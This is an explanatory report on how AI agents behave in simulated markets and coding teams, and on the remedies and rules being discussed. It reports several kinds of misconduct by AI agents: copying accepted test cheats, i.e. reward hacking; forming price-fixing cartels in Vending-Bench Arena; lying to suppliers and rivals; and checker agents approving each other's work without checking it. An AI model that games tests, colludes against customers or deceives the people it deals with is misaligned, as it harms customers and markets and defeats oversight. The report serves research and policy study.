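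Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. With only 84 trials, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 4%. Other tests rank the models differently. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* that agents running small open-weight models could pass reward hacking on to stronger commercial models. According to Vaid, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study.

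The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a less controlled case in which cheating spread among Google DeepMind agents working on mathematics problems, while about a quarter of the agents objected.

### What teammates can show about rivals

Vaid's agents were teammates. None gained from another's failure, and honest agents didn't lose customers or prizes to cheaters. The experiments therefore show that accepted cheating can spread without competition, but not whether competition would make it spread faster.

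Competition could make AI agents more or less likely to cheat. If there is only one prize, an honest agent falls behind those that cheat and has more reason to copy them. But rivals usually hide their methods, so there may be less to copy, and they have good reason to report one another. Reporting can help if it comes early. When a cheat wasn't marked as accepted in the record, a warning from an honest teammate cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

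*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested how agents react to news from outside their own team. Twelve models acted as company purchasing assistants under a regulation that called for certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. News that a peer had escaped an audit significantly reduced compliance in only two models, by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

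News of a punishment had a stronger effect. When the threatened fine was small, news that a regulator had fined a peer company raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92%.

Vaid's agents may have been more easily influenced because they saw working code and knew that their own system had accepted it. The purchasing agents learned only that someone else had been lucky. Competing firms are probably more like the purchasing agents, since they hear about fines and scandals but rarely see how a rival cheated.

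In Li and colleagues' vending-machine simulation, where the agents were true rivals, the odds that an agent's reply would be improper were 1.65 times as high if the email it had received was improper. The agent may have been retaliating or copying, or both emails may have come out of the same difficult negotiation.

### Which pressures cause rule-breaking?

Three of the four pressures can cause some models to deceive or break rules with no rival present. The evidence is strongest for targets that an agent can't meet honestly and for cheating that the system has accepted, because the experimenters changed the pressure but not the task. Training a model to persuade can also make it dishonest, though El and Zou found that the effect varies with the model and the audience.

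The evidence that rivalry itself pushes agents to deceive or break rules is weaker. It comes mainly from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in an experiment where agents benefited directly from harming their rival, and newer models from the same company didn't harm the rival. Competition may matter more because it creates the other pressures. It gives companies a reason to train agents that sell, and it lowers profits, which makes the agents' targets harder to meet.

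A direct test would give agents the same job, the same target and the same reward for breaking a rule, and change only whether a rival is present. If the agents broke the rule equally often with and without a rival, owners could focus on training, targets and checks on the work.

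## Do competing AI agents collude?

In most of the markets described so far, profits shrank as rivals arrived. But rivals can also keep their profits by choosing not to compete. If they hold prices or profits above the competitive level without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion. The sellers then keep their shared advantage at their customers' expense.

### Two machines, one drink

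Suppose two vending machines stand side by side and sell the same drink, which costs each seller $1.50. Every day 100 people buy one from whichever machine is cheaper, as long as the price is no more than $2.50. If both charge $2.50, each gets 50 customers and makes a $50 profit a day. If one then cuts its price to $2.49, it gets all 100 customers and makes $99.

Sellers who thought only about today would keep undercutting each other until the price reached about $1.51, where each earns 50 cents a day. But these two compete every day. If one cuts its price and the other responds by dropping to $1.51 the next day, the first seller gains $49 once and then loses about $50 on each day of the price war. Even a one-day war makes the cut unprofitable. Two sellers who both understand this can hold the price at $2.50 without communicating.

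The four traders in the $10 example would also earn more if they all traded less. The asset would then stay $5 too cheap instead of $2, so collusion among traders makes the price less accurate.

### Programs that learned to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would learn to collude. The programs used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running score for each price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It tries prices at random at first, then increasingly picks the one with the best score. The programs could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

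Two programs captured about 85% of the gap between competitive profit and monopoly profit. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too, and both prices rose back over the next several rounds. The programs had learned to answer a price cut with another, the same threat that keeps the price at $2.50 in the vending example. Collusion weakened with more sellers, and that share fell to 64% with three and 56% with four.

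The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn to collude. A shop that let its software experiment for that long would lose a lot of money, and its market would probably change before the software finished learning.

### Trading programs that hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) moved this kind of experiment to a financial market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Several Q-learning programs with the same information about an asset traded it alongside noise traders in a market similar to Kyle's. The programs earned more than they would have by competing, for reasons that depended on how much noise there was.

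When there was little noise trading and prices were not very efficient to begin with, the programs colluded through the threat of punishment. They couldn't see each other's orders, but an unusually large price move suggested that someone had bought too much. They traded cautiously as long as price moves were normal. After an unusually large move, they traded aggressively for a while, which cut everyone's profits. This doesn't work when noise trading is heavy, because a large price move may then have nothing to do with a rival.

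Under heavy noise, the programs colluded by accident, because they all learned badly in the same way. Suppose a cautious order always earns $3, while an aggressive one is equally likely to earn $14 or lose $6, an average gain of $4. A program that loses on its first few aggressive orders gives them a low score and stops placing them, so it never gets the results that would correct the score. A program that wins on its first few keeps placing them, and its inflated score falls back towards $4. Because only the inflated scores get corrected, most of the programs end up too cautious. When every trader is too cautious, joint profits stay high. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity".

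Prices reflected less of the traders' information in both cases. Accidental collusion seems harder to police because investigators would find no agreement, threat or intent. It may also be more fragile, because a trader with a better learning method would notice that the others were buying too little and buy more. The profits therefore last only while all the traders share the flaw.

Shared learning flaws can also make traders too aggressive instead of collusive, as happened with the neural-network traders that Gufler and colleagues simulated. Those agents had no way to punish one another, and they used a different learning method. So whether learning traders drift into collusion probably depends a lot on the algorithm.

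### Feeding a trend

Dou and Goldstein have since turned to AI traders that plan ahead. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how informed AI speculators "could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors". These investors, also called trend followers, buy after a price rises and sell after it falls. The idea that speculators can profit by starting a trend dates back at least to a 1990 model by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann.

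A small example shows where coordination matters. An asset is worth $100 and trades at $100. Each unit bought raises the price by $1, and each unit sold lowers it by $1. Two speculators buy 2 units each, which raises the price to $104. The next day, trend followers buy 8 units, 2 for every dollar of that rise, while the speculators sell their 4. The price rises to $108, so the trend followers pay $8 per unit more than the asset is worth, and each speculator makes $8 by selling 2 units bought at $104.

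Either speculator could make more by betraying the other. If one sells 4 units instead of 2, shorting the extra two, the price reaches only $106. Once the price has returned to $100, the betrayer has made $16 and its partner $4. The scheme therefore needs some restraint, which two planning agents might learn if they expect to repeat it. It also creates a mispricing, whereas ordinary collusion, in which traders hold back, leaves an existing one in place.

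LLM agents could well be among the victims. The agents on both DX platforms often bought assets whose prices had just jumped, as trend followers do.

### Language models set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the first well-known pricing experiment with language models, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). They put GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's and told them to pursue long-run profit, without mentioning collusion. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level within 300 rounds. They needed far fewer rounds than Q-learning programs because language models have already been trained on text about price wars. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. Agents told that undercutting a competitor sells more of the product charged less, but still above the competitive level.

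In 2026, however, Li and colleagues cited a finding by Keppo et al. that collusion among LLM pricing agents weakens when the agents differ as much as they typically do in real deployments. Calvano's sellers were identical programs with identical costs, which probably made it easier for them to settle on the same price. Newer simulations also let agents write to each other, so they can propose a price openly instead of discovering it by trial and error.

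### Price agreements in Vending-Bench Arena

The best-known of these simulations comes from the AI-testing company Andon Labs. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make money from a vending machine. The agent finds suppliers online, negotiates by email and pays a $2 daily fee. It goes out of business if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs tells the agent it will be judged "solely" on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, the agents share a location and its customers. They can see each other's prices, email each other and trade money or goods, but each gets its own score.

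Agents in the Arena can email each other, so most of their collusion is explicit. According to the blog Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals in one game to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. Li and colleagues reproduce an email in which Opus suggested these prices to Gemini 3 Pro "to keep margins healthy for everyone".

Conduct has varied a lot from one model to the next, and it hasn't improved steadily:

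| Model | When reported (2026) | Conduct in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Organized a price agreement among four agents |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May–June | Joined price agreements, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| GPT-5.5 | June | Never accepted an invitation to collude |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | The only agent to start price collusion in five games |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
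| Claude Opus 5 | July–September | Proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | September | No collusion in four games |

Some agents threatened a price war, much as the theory predicts. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a game in which Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. After a rival cut prices, Opus 4.8 warned that the rival "would bleed out first" in a price war and asked it to restore the old prices.

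The agents often described collusion as wrong. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Fable 5 calls price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and later in the same run considers presenting it as "market stabilization". In other business simulations at Andon, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

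Fable 5 colluded but finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. One possible reason is that a seller that refuses to join a cartel can profit from its members' high prices. But Fable 5 also did worse than the best models when it ran a business alone, so collusion may not explain its result.

### A minimum price that lasted until someone undercut it

In July 2026, Andon put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 in the same game. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

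*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same game, describes what followed. Opus's water sales dropped to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report Sol, because it considered the undercutting competition, not fraud. When Opus then matched the $2.14 price, Sol complained to the agents' "management" and asked it to fine or disqualify Opus. Management gave every complaint the same noncommittal reply and never stepped in.

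Sol's undercutting barely helped customers at that point, because it lowered the price of a bottle only from $2.15 to $2.14 and the margin over cost from 65 cents to 64. Matching a rival's cut is also a mild punishment. Sol sold more for a while and then went back to sharing the market at almost the same price, so cheating was profitable. To deter it, Opus would have had to drop its price much further for a time.

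### The September games

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports scores for three later models, both running alone and competing against each other. Press coverage sometimes confuses the two kinds of score. For example, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Opus 5's $11,182 to "competitive" operation, but Andon lists that figure as the model's average when running alone.

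| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. Together, the three models ended with 22% less money than they made alone, as expected of sellers who compete without colluding. The averages come from six solo runs and four Arena games, so the individual differences are rough. The same comparison would be useful for a group that did form a cartel, because members making nearly as much in the Arena as alone would show that the collusion was working.

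A model that accepts invitations to collude but never sends any would appear not to collude in a group where no other model sends them either. Opus 5.5's record is more convincing because Andon found about thirty occasions on which it considered colluding and decided against it. All three models still lied to suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon had caught doing so.

### What the agents wrote to each other

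Andon chose striking examples for its posts. A more systematic August 2026 study of Arena emails by Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Andon, covers 20 games with 13 models. They counted any proposal to fix retail prices or divide up customers as improper, even if the agents never acted on it. They didn't count sharing a bulk order with a rival or raising prices independently.

Collusion made up about a fifth of the improper emails (roughly 2.6% of all emails), and false claims made up about two thirds. Even a few collusive emails can do a lot of harm, because one accepted proposal can set prices for months.

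Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. The researchers had a language model read summaries of the agents' reasoning, and it found no explicit plan to mislead in any of the 131 false-claim emails that had a summary. Clear intent was more common in the emails about collusion. The summaries leave out much of an agent's reasoning, so the true figures could be higher. In another 69 emails that had seemed harmless, the reasoning showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something.

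The events before an email give some clues about why agents misbehave. Agents tended to answer one improper email with another, which was the strongest link and held under different statistical methods. The evidence for a link with low stock is weaker. When other companies' models classified the emails, the increase in odds fell from 58% to between 31% and 36% and was no longer statistically significant. Falling revenue had no detectable effect, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

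The odds of an improper email also fell by about 10% every 30 days over the year. This may seem surprising, since an agent near the end of the game has less to fear from revenge. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that agents test their rivals early and then settle into a routine.

The agents made 137 false claims about payments, all of which they could have checked against their bank records. In 73% of these cases, the agent had looked at those records within the previous simulated day. These agents may have misread the records, forgotten them or lied.

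Agents kept 57% of the promises of money or goods they made to rivals in improper emails, compared with 32% of those they made in ordinary emails. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents were not simply confused.

### Would agents do this in a real market?

The number of games is small, and a model that colludes in as many as half of its games could plausibly show no collusion in four. Opus 5 took part in cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 never did, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two models also faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed a cartel itself.

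Enforcement in the Arena was close to nonexistent, even when Sol and Opus complained. In the real world, companies can face large fines for price-fixing, and the emails would be excellent evidence. Li and colleagues point out that under US and EU law, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal even if they never carry it out. Some evidence suggests that agents would respond to enforcement. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down collusion because it was "probably against the rules", and in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, news of a fine made one model far more compliant.

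But enforcement would help less against tacit collusion. US law generally allows competitors to charge the same high price if each decides to do so independently. An agent that learns not to send incriminating emails could keep its prices high by watching its rivals, as Calvano's programs did.

The instructions also give agents the goal of the largest possible bank balance and include nothing about the law, whereas a careful company would presumably tell its agent to follow competition rules. The Arena is therefore a poor guide to how often agents would collude in a well-run business, but a better guide to what might happen if an owner gave an agent a profit target and then stopped supervising it. Many agents also realized that they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse their behavior, so they might act more carefully if real customers would lose money.

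The customers are also simpler than real ones. They nearly always choose the cheapest option, so a seller can take all of a rival's sales by cutting its price by one cent, which makes cheating on an agreement unusually tempting. But there are only three or four sellers and they can see each other's prices, which makes an agreement easier to reach and monitor.

Evidence from real markets is thin, and the best of it predates LLM agents. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German gas stations after pricing software became widely available. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no competitors nearby, which suggests the software changed how stations competed and didn't just help them set better prices. The researchers had no list of users, so they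 inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's pricing.

Andon Labs has since begun *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest with real businesses. The shops shown include one for funeral programs and one for translations, and none had made more than four sales. They sell different things to different people, so the contest provides little evidence about price-fixing so far.

Deliberate collusion seems less of a worry in financial markets. Orders are largely anonymous, and there may be thousands of traders, so a trader who stops colluding is hard to identify and harder to punish. The exceptions are parts of the market where a few firms do most of the trading, such as the high-frequency races in London.

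### What breaks an agreement

The vending example can show how long a price war must last to deter cheating. Suppose N sellers share $100 of daily profit, and a cheater can take almost all of it for T days before the others respond. Each day of cheating gains 100 − 100/N dollars, and each day of a price war costs the cheater its usual share of 100/N. Dividing the total gain by the daily cost gives

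days of price war needed = (N − 1) × T.

| Sellers | Others respond after 1 day | Others respond after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 day | 7 days |
| 4 | 3 days | 21 days |
| 10 | 9 days | 63 days |

A price war costs the punishers money too, so a threat to fight for 63 days is hard to believe. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts are the main danger to a cartel for this reason. Vending machines display their prices, so rivals can detect a cut quickly, but a wholesaler that offers discounts in private emails could cheat for months. Noise in trading markets similarly hides extra orders, which is why Dou, Goldstein and Ji's programs could punish each other only when there was little noise.

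A newcomer raises N and may not know or care about the existing arrangement. It can enter at $2.40, take all 100 customers and earn $90 a day until the others respond. If they let it join instead, everyone's share shrinks. With a daily fee of $2 per machine, sellers could keep arriving until 50 of them split the $100, and none would make a profit even with customers still paying $2.50. Unless something keeps newcomers out, they erode the sellers' profits whether or not the price falls.

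Collusion among LLM agents may recover from a newcomer's arrival better than collusion among older pricing programs. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Q-learning programs stop colluding when they meet a new rival. Cahyono tested LLM agents on a different kind of task, in which two agents checked each other's work and earned a reward for approving it. Pairs that had learned to approve work without checking it often kept doing so after being told the reward had stopped.

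When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair and withdrew the reward, the newcomer never approved unchecked work, although the remaining agent often did. When the reward stayed in place, the new pair colluded again, even if the newcomer ran a different model. Erasing the agents' memory ended the collusion every time. The agents in these tasks were not undercutting each other, whereas a newcomer to a market could earn more by taking customers than by colluding. But a seller that remembers how the last agreement worked, and can explain it in an email, may be able to form another quickly.

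## What could reduce the risk of many agents failing together?

The agents in the simulated crashes sold at the same time because they reacted alike to a headline, a falling price or a safety rule. Unlike sellers who fix prices, they had no agreement for a regulator to find. A remedy has to stop the selling, spread it out or make the agents less alike. Researchers have tried all three on AI agents, but so far only in simulations.

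### Halts and loss limits

US exchanges already pause trading when a share's price moves too fast. For large stocks, the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their simulated market, but the false headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still fell by 8.2%.

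The rule missed these crashes because the average was falling too. Suppose a $100 share loses $2 a minute for four minutes. Its price is then $92, but its five-minute average is $96.80. The limit is 5% below that average, or $91.96, so the price never reaches it. When a large outside seller caused the crash, trading did pause about twice per run. But the agents' orders waited in line during each pause, and the agents still made the crash worse.

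Wang and Saxena also tested three controls that work outside the language model:

- A freeze blocks agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp one-minute fall.
- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. (This control also caps each agent's holding at 300 shares.)
- A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

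The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents. The moderate outside seller sells 120,000 shares in ten minutes, and the heavy one sells 220,000 in five.

| | False headline | Moderate outside seller | Heavy outside seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
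| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

The freeze does well in every column because it blocks orders regardless of what prompted them. The loss limit acts only after an agent has lost money, and 6% of the headline runs still ended in a crash with it in place. When both measures were used, agents running any of the three models no longer caused a crash or deepened one.

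The loss limit works only if it stops the agent from trading. An ordinary stop-loss instead sells the position once the loss reaches a set level. With a stop-loss at the same 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their own thresholds. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent with firm limits outside the prompt, including caps on trade size and a halt on new positions after large losses. The agent also has a stop-loss, which may protect a lone agent but could be dangerous if thousands of agents held the same position.

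The source check helps only against false news, and it fails if a second outlet copies the first. When it failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs. The real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so checking the source's name probably wouldn't have caught any of them. Agents could also warn one another, but in Vaid's coding experiments warnings did little once the system had accepted a cheat.

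In these tests, every agent had the same controls. If only half of 400 agents had the freeze, the other 200 would probably still crash the market, since 200 unprotected agents crashed it in about nine out of ten runs. So voluntary adoption by the more careful developers might not be enough.

Wang and Saxena examined the seven published designs with released code and found that none enforces a stop-loss, a position cap or a loss limit outside the language model. QuantAgent's paper describes a stop-loss and a risk agent that its released code doesn't contain. The seven designs are research prototypes that can't place orders, so anyone who connects one to a brokerage account has to add limits or rely on the broker's. Commercial systems can be stricter. DX Terminal Pro, for example, capped trade sizes outside the model.

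### What a halt costs

The freeze starts when the price falls in one minute by more than three times its usual variation. In this calm simulated market, that is only about 0.2%, by a rough calculation from the simulation's settings. The agents' own trades could cause a fall that small. In an hour without any shock, trading froze an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. Raising the trigger to five times the usual variation reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5, and crashes still stayed close to the size they were without agents.

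Real markets would probably produce more false alarms than the simulation, which draws its random price changes from a bell curve. Real prices make sudden large moves more often than a bell curve predicts.

A halt could also trap investors in a share whose value has really fallen. To test this, Wang and Saxena simulated true bad news that lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors ended up 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held on. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value. But the simulated value traders always know what the share is worth and keep trading. In a real panic, buyers may be unsure of the value and stay away, so investors who can't sell might still suffer.

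### Spreading out the selling

Kohli tested remedies for a slower problem, in which agents managing people's savings all cut their stock holdings within days of each other. Three remedies change how agents trade. Staged orders spread each trade over five days. Varied settings give agents different volatility limits and loss thresholds. A participation limit applies when the agents' combined trading passes 20% of a day's volume, and caps it at 10%. Other remedies change what agents believe, for example by having them use models from more companies.

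| Measure | Change in extreme five-day loss | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Staged orders | −24% | ±6 |
| Varied settings | −52% | ±6 |
| Participation limit | −35% | ±4 |
| All three together | −63% | ±4 |
| Ten equal model companies | 0% | ±5 |
| Random noise in agents' views (strongest version) | +12% | ±4 |

A 63% reduction would shrink the 1.41% loss in Kohli's main case to about 0.5%. The three trading measures would have cut losses by 76% if they worked independently, so their effects partly overlap. Varied settings provide most of the benefit. The participation limit applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on 0.7% of days with the other two measures in place.

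The best measure depends on the safety rule the agents follow. When every agent cut its holdings in response to volatility, varied settings reduced extreme losses by 65% and staged orders reduced them by 19%. When every agent responded to its past losses instead, staged orders worked better than varied settings.

Kohli describes the combination as having no measurable cost to clients, though there could still be a cost that the simulation didn't detect. In 14 alternative versions of the simulation, the estimated effect on clients ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and none was distinguishable from zero. Tighter limits can be very intrusive. The strictest participation limit cut extreme losses by 59% when used alone, but it applied on 54% of days, so it was closer to a permanent restriction than an emergency measure.

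Wang and Saxena's results suggest that spreading sales over a few minutes helps less. When each agent split its sale into four orders within its four-minute cycle, 200 agents no longer crashed the market after the false headline, but 400 agents still crashed it every time.

Kohli also assumes that every agent follows the measure being tested. A firm that staged its sales while its rivals sold at once might get worse prices than they did. If so, firms would have a reason to abandon staging during a crisis, when it would help the market most.

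### Would more model companies help?

Kohli's result for ten equal companies suggests that any benefit is unlikely to be large, at least in a simulation where the choice of model doesn't affect an agent's safety rules.

Ross and colleagues doubt the value of using models from more companies because they think capable models behave alike whoever makes them. They tested too few models to show this, but their risk-floor formula supports the doubt, since mixing models from different companies can't remove errors that all the models share.

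In the forecasting results from Begin and colleagues, copies of one model had an error correlation of 0.68, and different models had a correlation of 0.40. If agents were spread equally over models from ten companies, the average correlation would be about 0.43, and the highest possible effective number of agents would rise from 1.5 to 2.3. Kohli's formula gives an effective number of 2.0 at today's market shares and 3.5 with unlimited variety. By either estimate, a drastic change in the AI industry would add the equivalent of about one independent investor.

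Diversity is still useful when a fault affects only one company's model, as in Kohli's test with a false signal.

Owners can also vary their agents' investment styles. Wang and Saxena told each agent to act as one of five types of investor, such as a buy-and-hold saver or a day trader. With 200 DeepSeek agents, this cut crashes after the false headline from about 93% of runs to 4%, because the patient investors kept their shares. With 400 agents, every run still crashed.

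Variety helps in a crash only if the new agents behave better than those they replace. Without the new styles, Luna agents had ignored falling prices, but those told to act as momentum traders sold as prices fell. As a result, 400 Luna agents turned the moderate outside sale into a crash every time, which they had never done before.

### Measuring a whole population

Ross and colleagues call for auditing correlation across populations of models, in addition to testing each model. Tests of a single agent don't show whether thousands of others would make the same mistake.

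One way to do this is in a laboratory, where an auditor would put many agents through a test like Ross and colleagues' 64 trading scenarios. To be realistic, the audit would have to use the same prompts, news feeds and safety settings that owners use, and give more weight to agents with more money. It should also include false news, because agents that behave differently on an ordinary day may react identically to a hoax. Auditors would need to repeat the audit whenever a company updated a widely used model.

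Another way is to measure real trades. Kohli shows that a regulator could do this without seeing any client's trades. Each firm scales every agent's daily trades to have an average of zero and a variance of one. The firms then add them all up. If S is the total for N agents and ρ is the average correlation, then

average of S² = N + N(N − 1)ρ, so N_eff = N² / (average of S²).

For 1,000 independent agents, the average of S² and the effective number are both 1,000. If ρ is 0.3, the average of S² rises to 300,700 and the effective number falls to 3.3. Firms could add random noise to the total so that nobody can work out an individual client's trades. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting Kohli tested, the noise changed the estimate by only about 0.2%.

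But a regulator that watched only the correlation between agents' trades might miss the risk of extreme losses. Kohli simulated 240 markets with randomly varied settings and used measurements from the first half of each to forecast extreme losses in the second. In markets held back for testing, correlation explained about 1% of the variation in losses, and the concentration of model companies explained none. An index combining the size of swings in agents' total trading with market volatility and price impact explained 56%.

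This makes sense, because agents can be nearly identical and still have too little money to move the market. But Kohli derived the index from the same assumptions about how agents trade and how prices respond that all 240 markets follow, so real data could rank the measures differently. Laboratory audits could also find shared weaknesses before any money is at risk, which is impossible with trading data.

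### Why firms keep choosing the same model

Even if an audit showed that a model had become too common, a firm would have little reason to give it up. Suppose ten firms can each earn an extra $1 million a year by switching to the strongest model, but each switch adds $3 million to the expected cost of crashes, which the ten firms share equally. A firm that switches gains $1 million and bears only $300,000 of the cost it adds. If all ten switch, each firm's share of the added cost rises to $3 million, leaving it with an expected net loss of $2 million.

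Ross and colleagues call this a collective action problem and suggest that solving it may take coordination that no firm can achieve alone. They mention training models to behave differently and requiring firms to disclose which models they use, but they test neither. Requiring varied safety settings may be easier, since a firm could keep its preferred model.

### Which rules are binding?

The binding rules on automated trading mostly apply to one firm at a time. Wang and Saxena point to two examples. In the US, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. In the EU, the RTS 6 regulation requires algorithmic traders to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders.

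These rules can stop a malfunctioning program from placing enormous orders, but they don't check whether thousands of customers' agents will sell at the same time. In Wang and Saxena's crash, each agent sells up to 300 shares that its owner already has, so its orders would probably not exceed a broker's credit limit.

Legislators have begun to ask about this gap, though their questions don't impose duties on firms. According to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent SEC Chair Paul Atkins 13 questions in June 2026 about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" by AI agents.

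### Warnings and guidance

The Bank of England has discussed the risk for several years. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall considered how firms' use of AI models could threaten financial stability. Hall is an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the UK financial system. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

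The same parliamentary committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected the criticism in April and said it was already running simulations focused on herding.

Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in her June speech *Agents of change* that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility. She asked whether markets need a kill switch that could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. In Project Logos, they observe LLM agents in a simulated market.

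Reuters reporter Phoebe Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, interpreted Breeden's speech as a possible move towards special rules for AI. Breeden was more cautious in the speech, saying that more sophisticated governance "may be needed" without announcing a rule.

Hall spoke on the subject again on November 11, in a speech the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned of collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity, which is investors' ability to find someone to trade with.

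International bodies have also concentrated on advice. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators in major economies, began a consultation on responsible AI adoption on June 10. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the board now has 12 practices, covering areas such as management oversight, testing and incident response. The practices are not legally binding, and good oversight within each firm may not reveal that many firms' agents act alike.

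In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, a report by its scientific advisers. Ross and colleagues cite it when they warn that similar models could make institutions' behavior more uniform and harder to supervise. Like the other warnings, the report creates no obligations for trading firms.

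Tobias Adrian, head of the International Monetary Fund's capital markets department, warned in his speech *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets, where no single exchange can stop all trading. He added that regulators may struggle to monitor interactions between agents in real time.

### Is AI trading still too small to matter?

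Regulators have a good case for waiting before they impose costly restrictions. According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee judged in November that the most important parts of the financial system still make only limited use of AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) opens with other concerns, including energy supplies, government debt and changing expectations about AI companies' earnings.

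An October survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority is consistent with this. Business Quarter reports that 46% of firms used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial services in general. Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

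The amounts of money are small too. In Kohli's mildest scenario, agents manage 1% of the stock market. Robinhood's agent accounts hold $250 million and would have to grow more than a thousandfold to reach 1% of the US market.

But agents could disrupt a thinly traded share with far less money than they would need to disrupt the whole market, and their use is growing quickly. The Financial Policy Committee therefore wants safeguards to develop as agents gain more authority, while Adrian argues that policymakers should not try to slow innovation.

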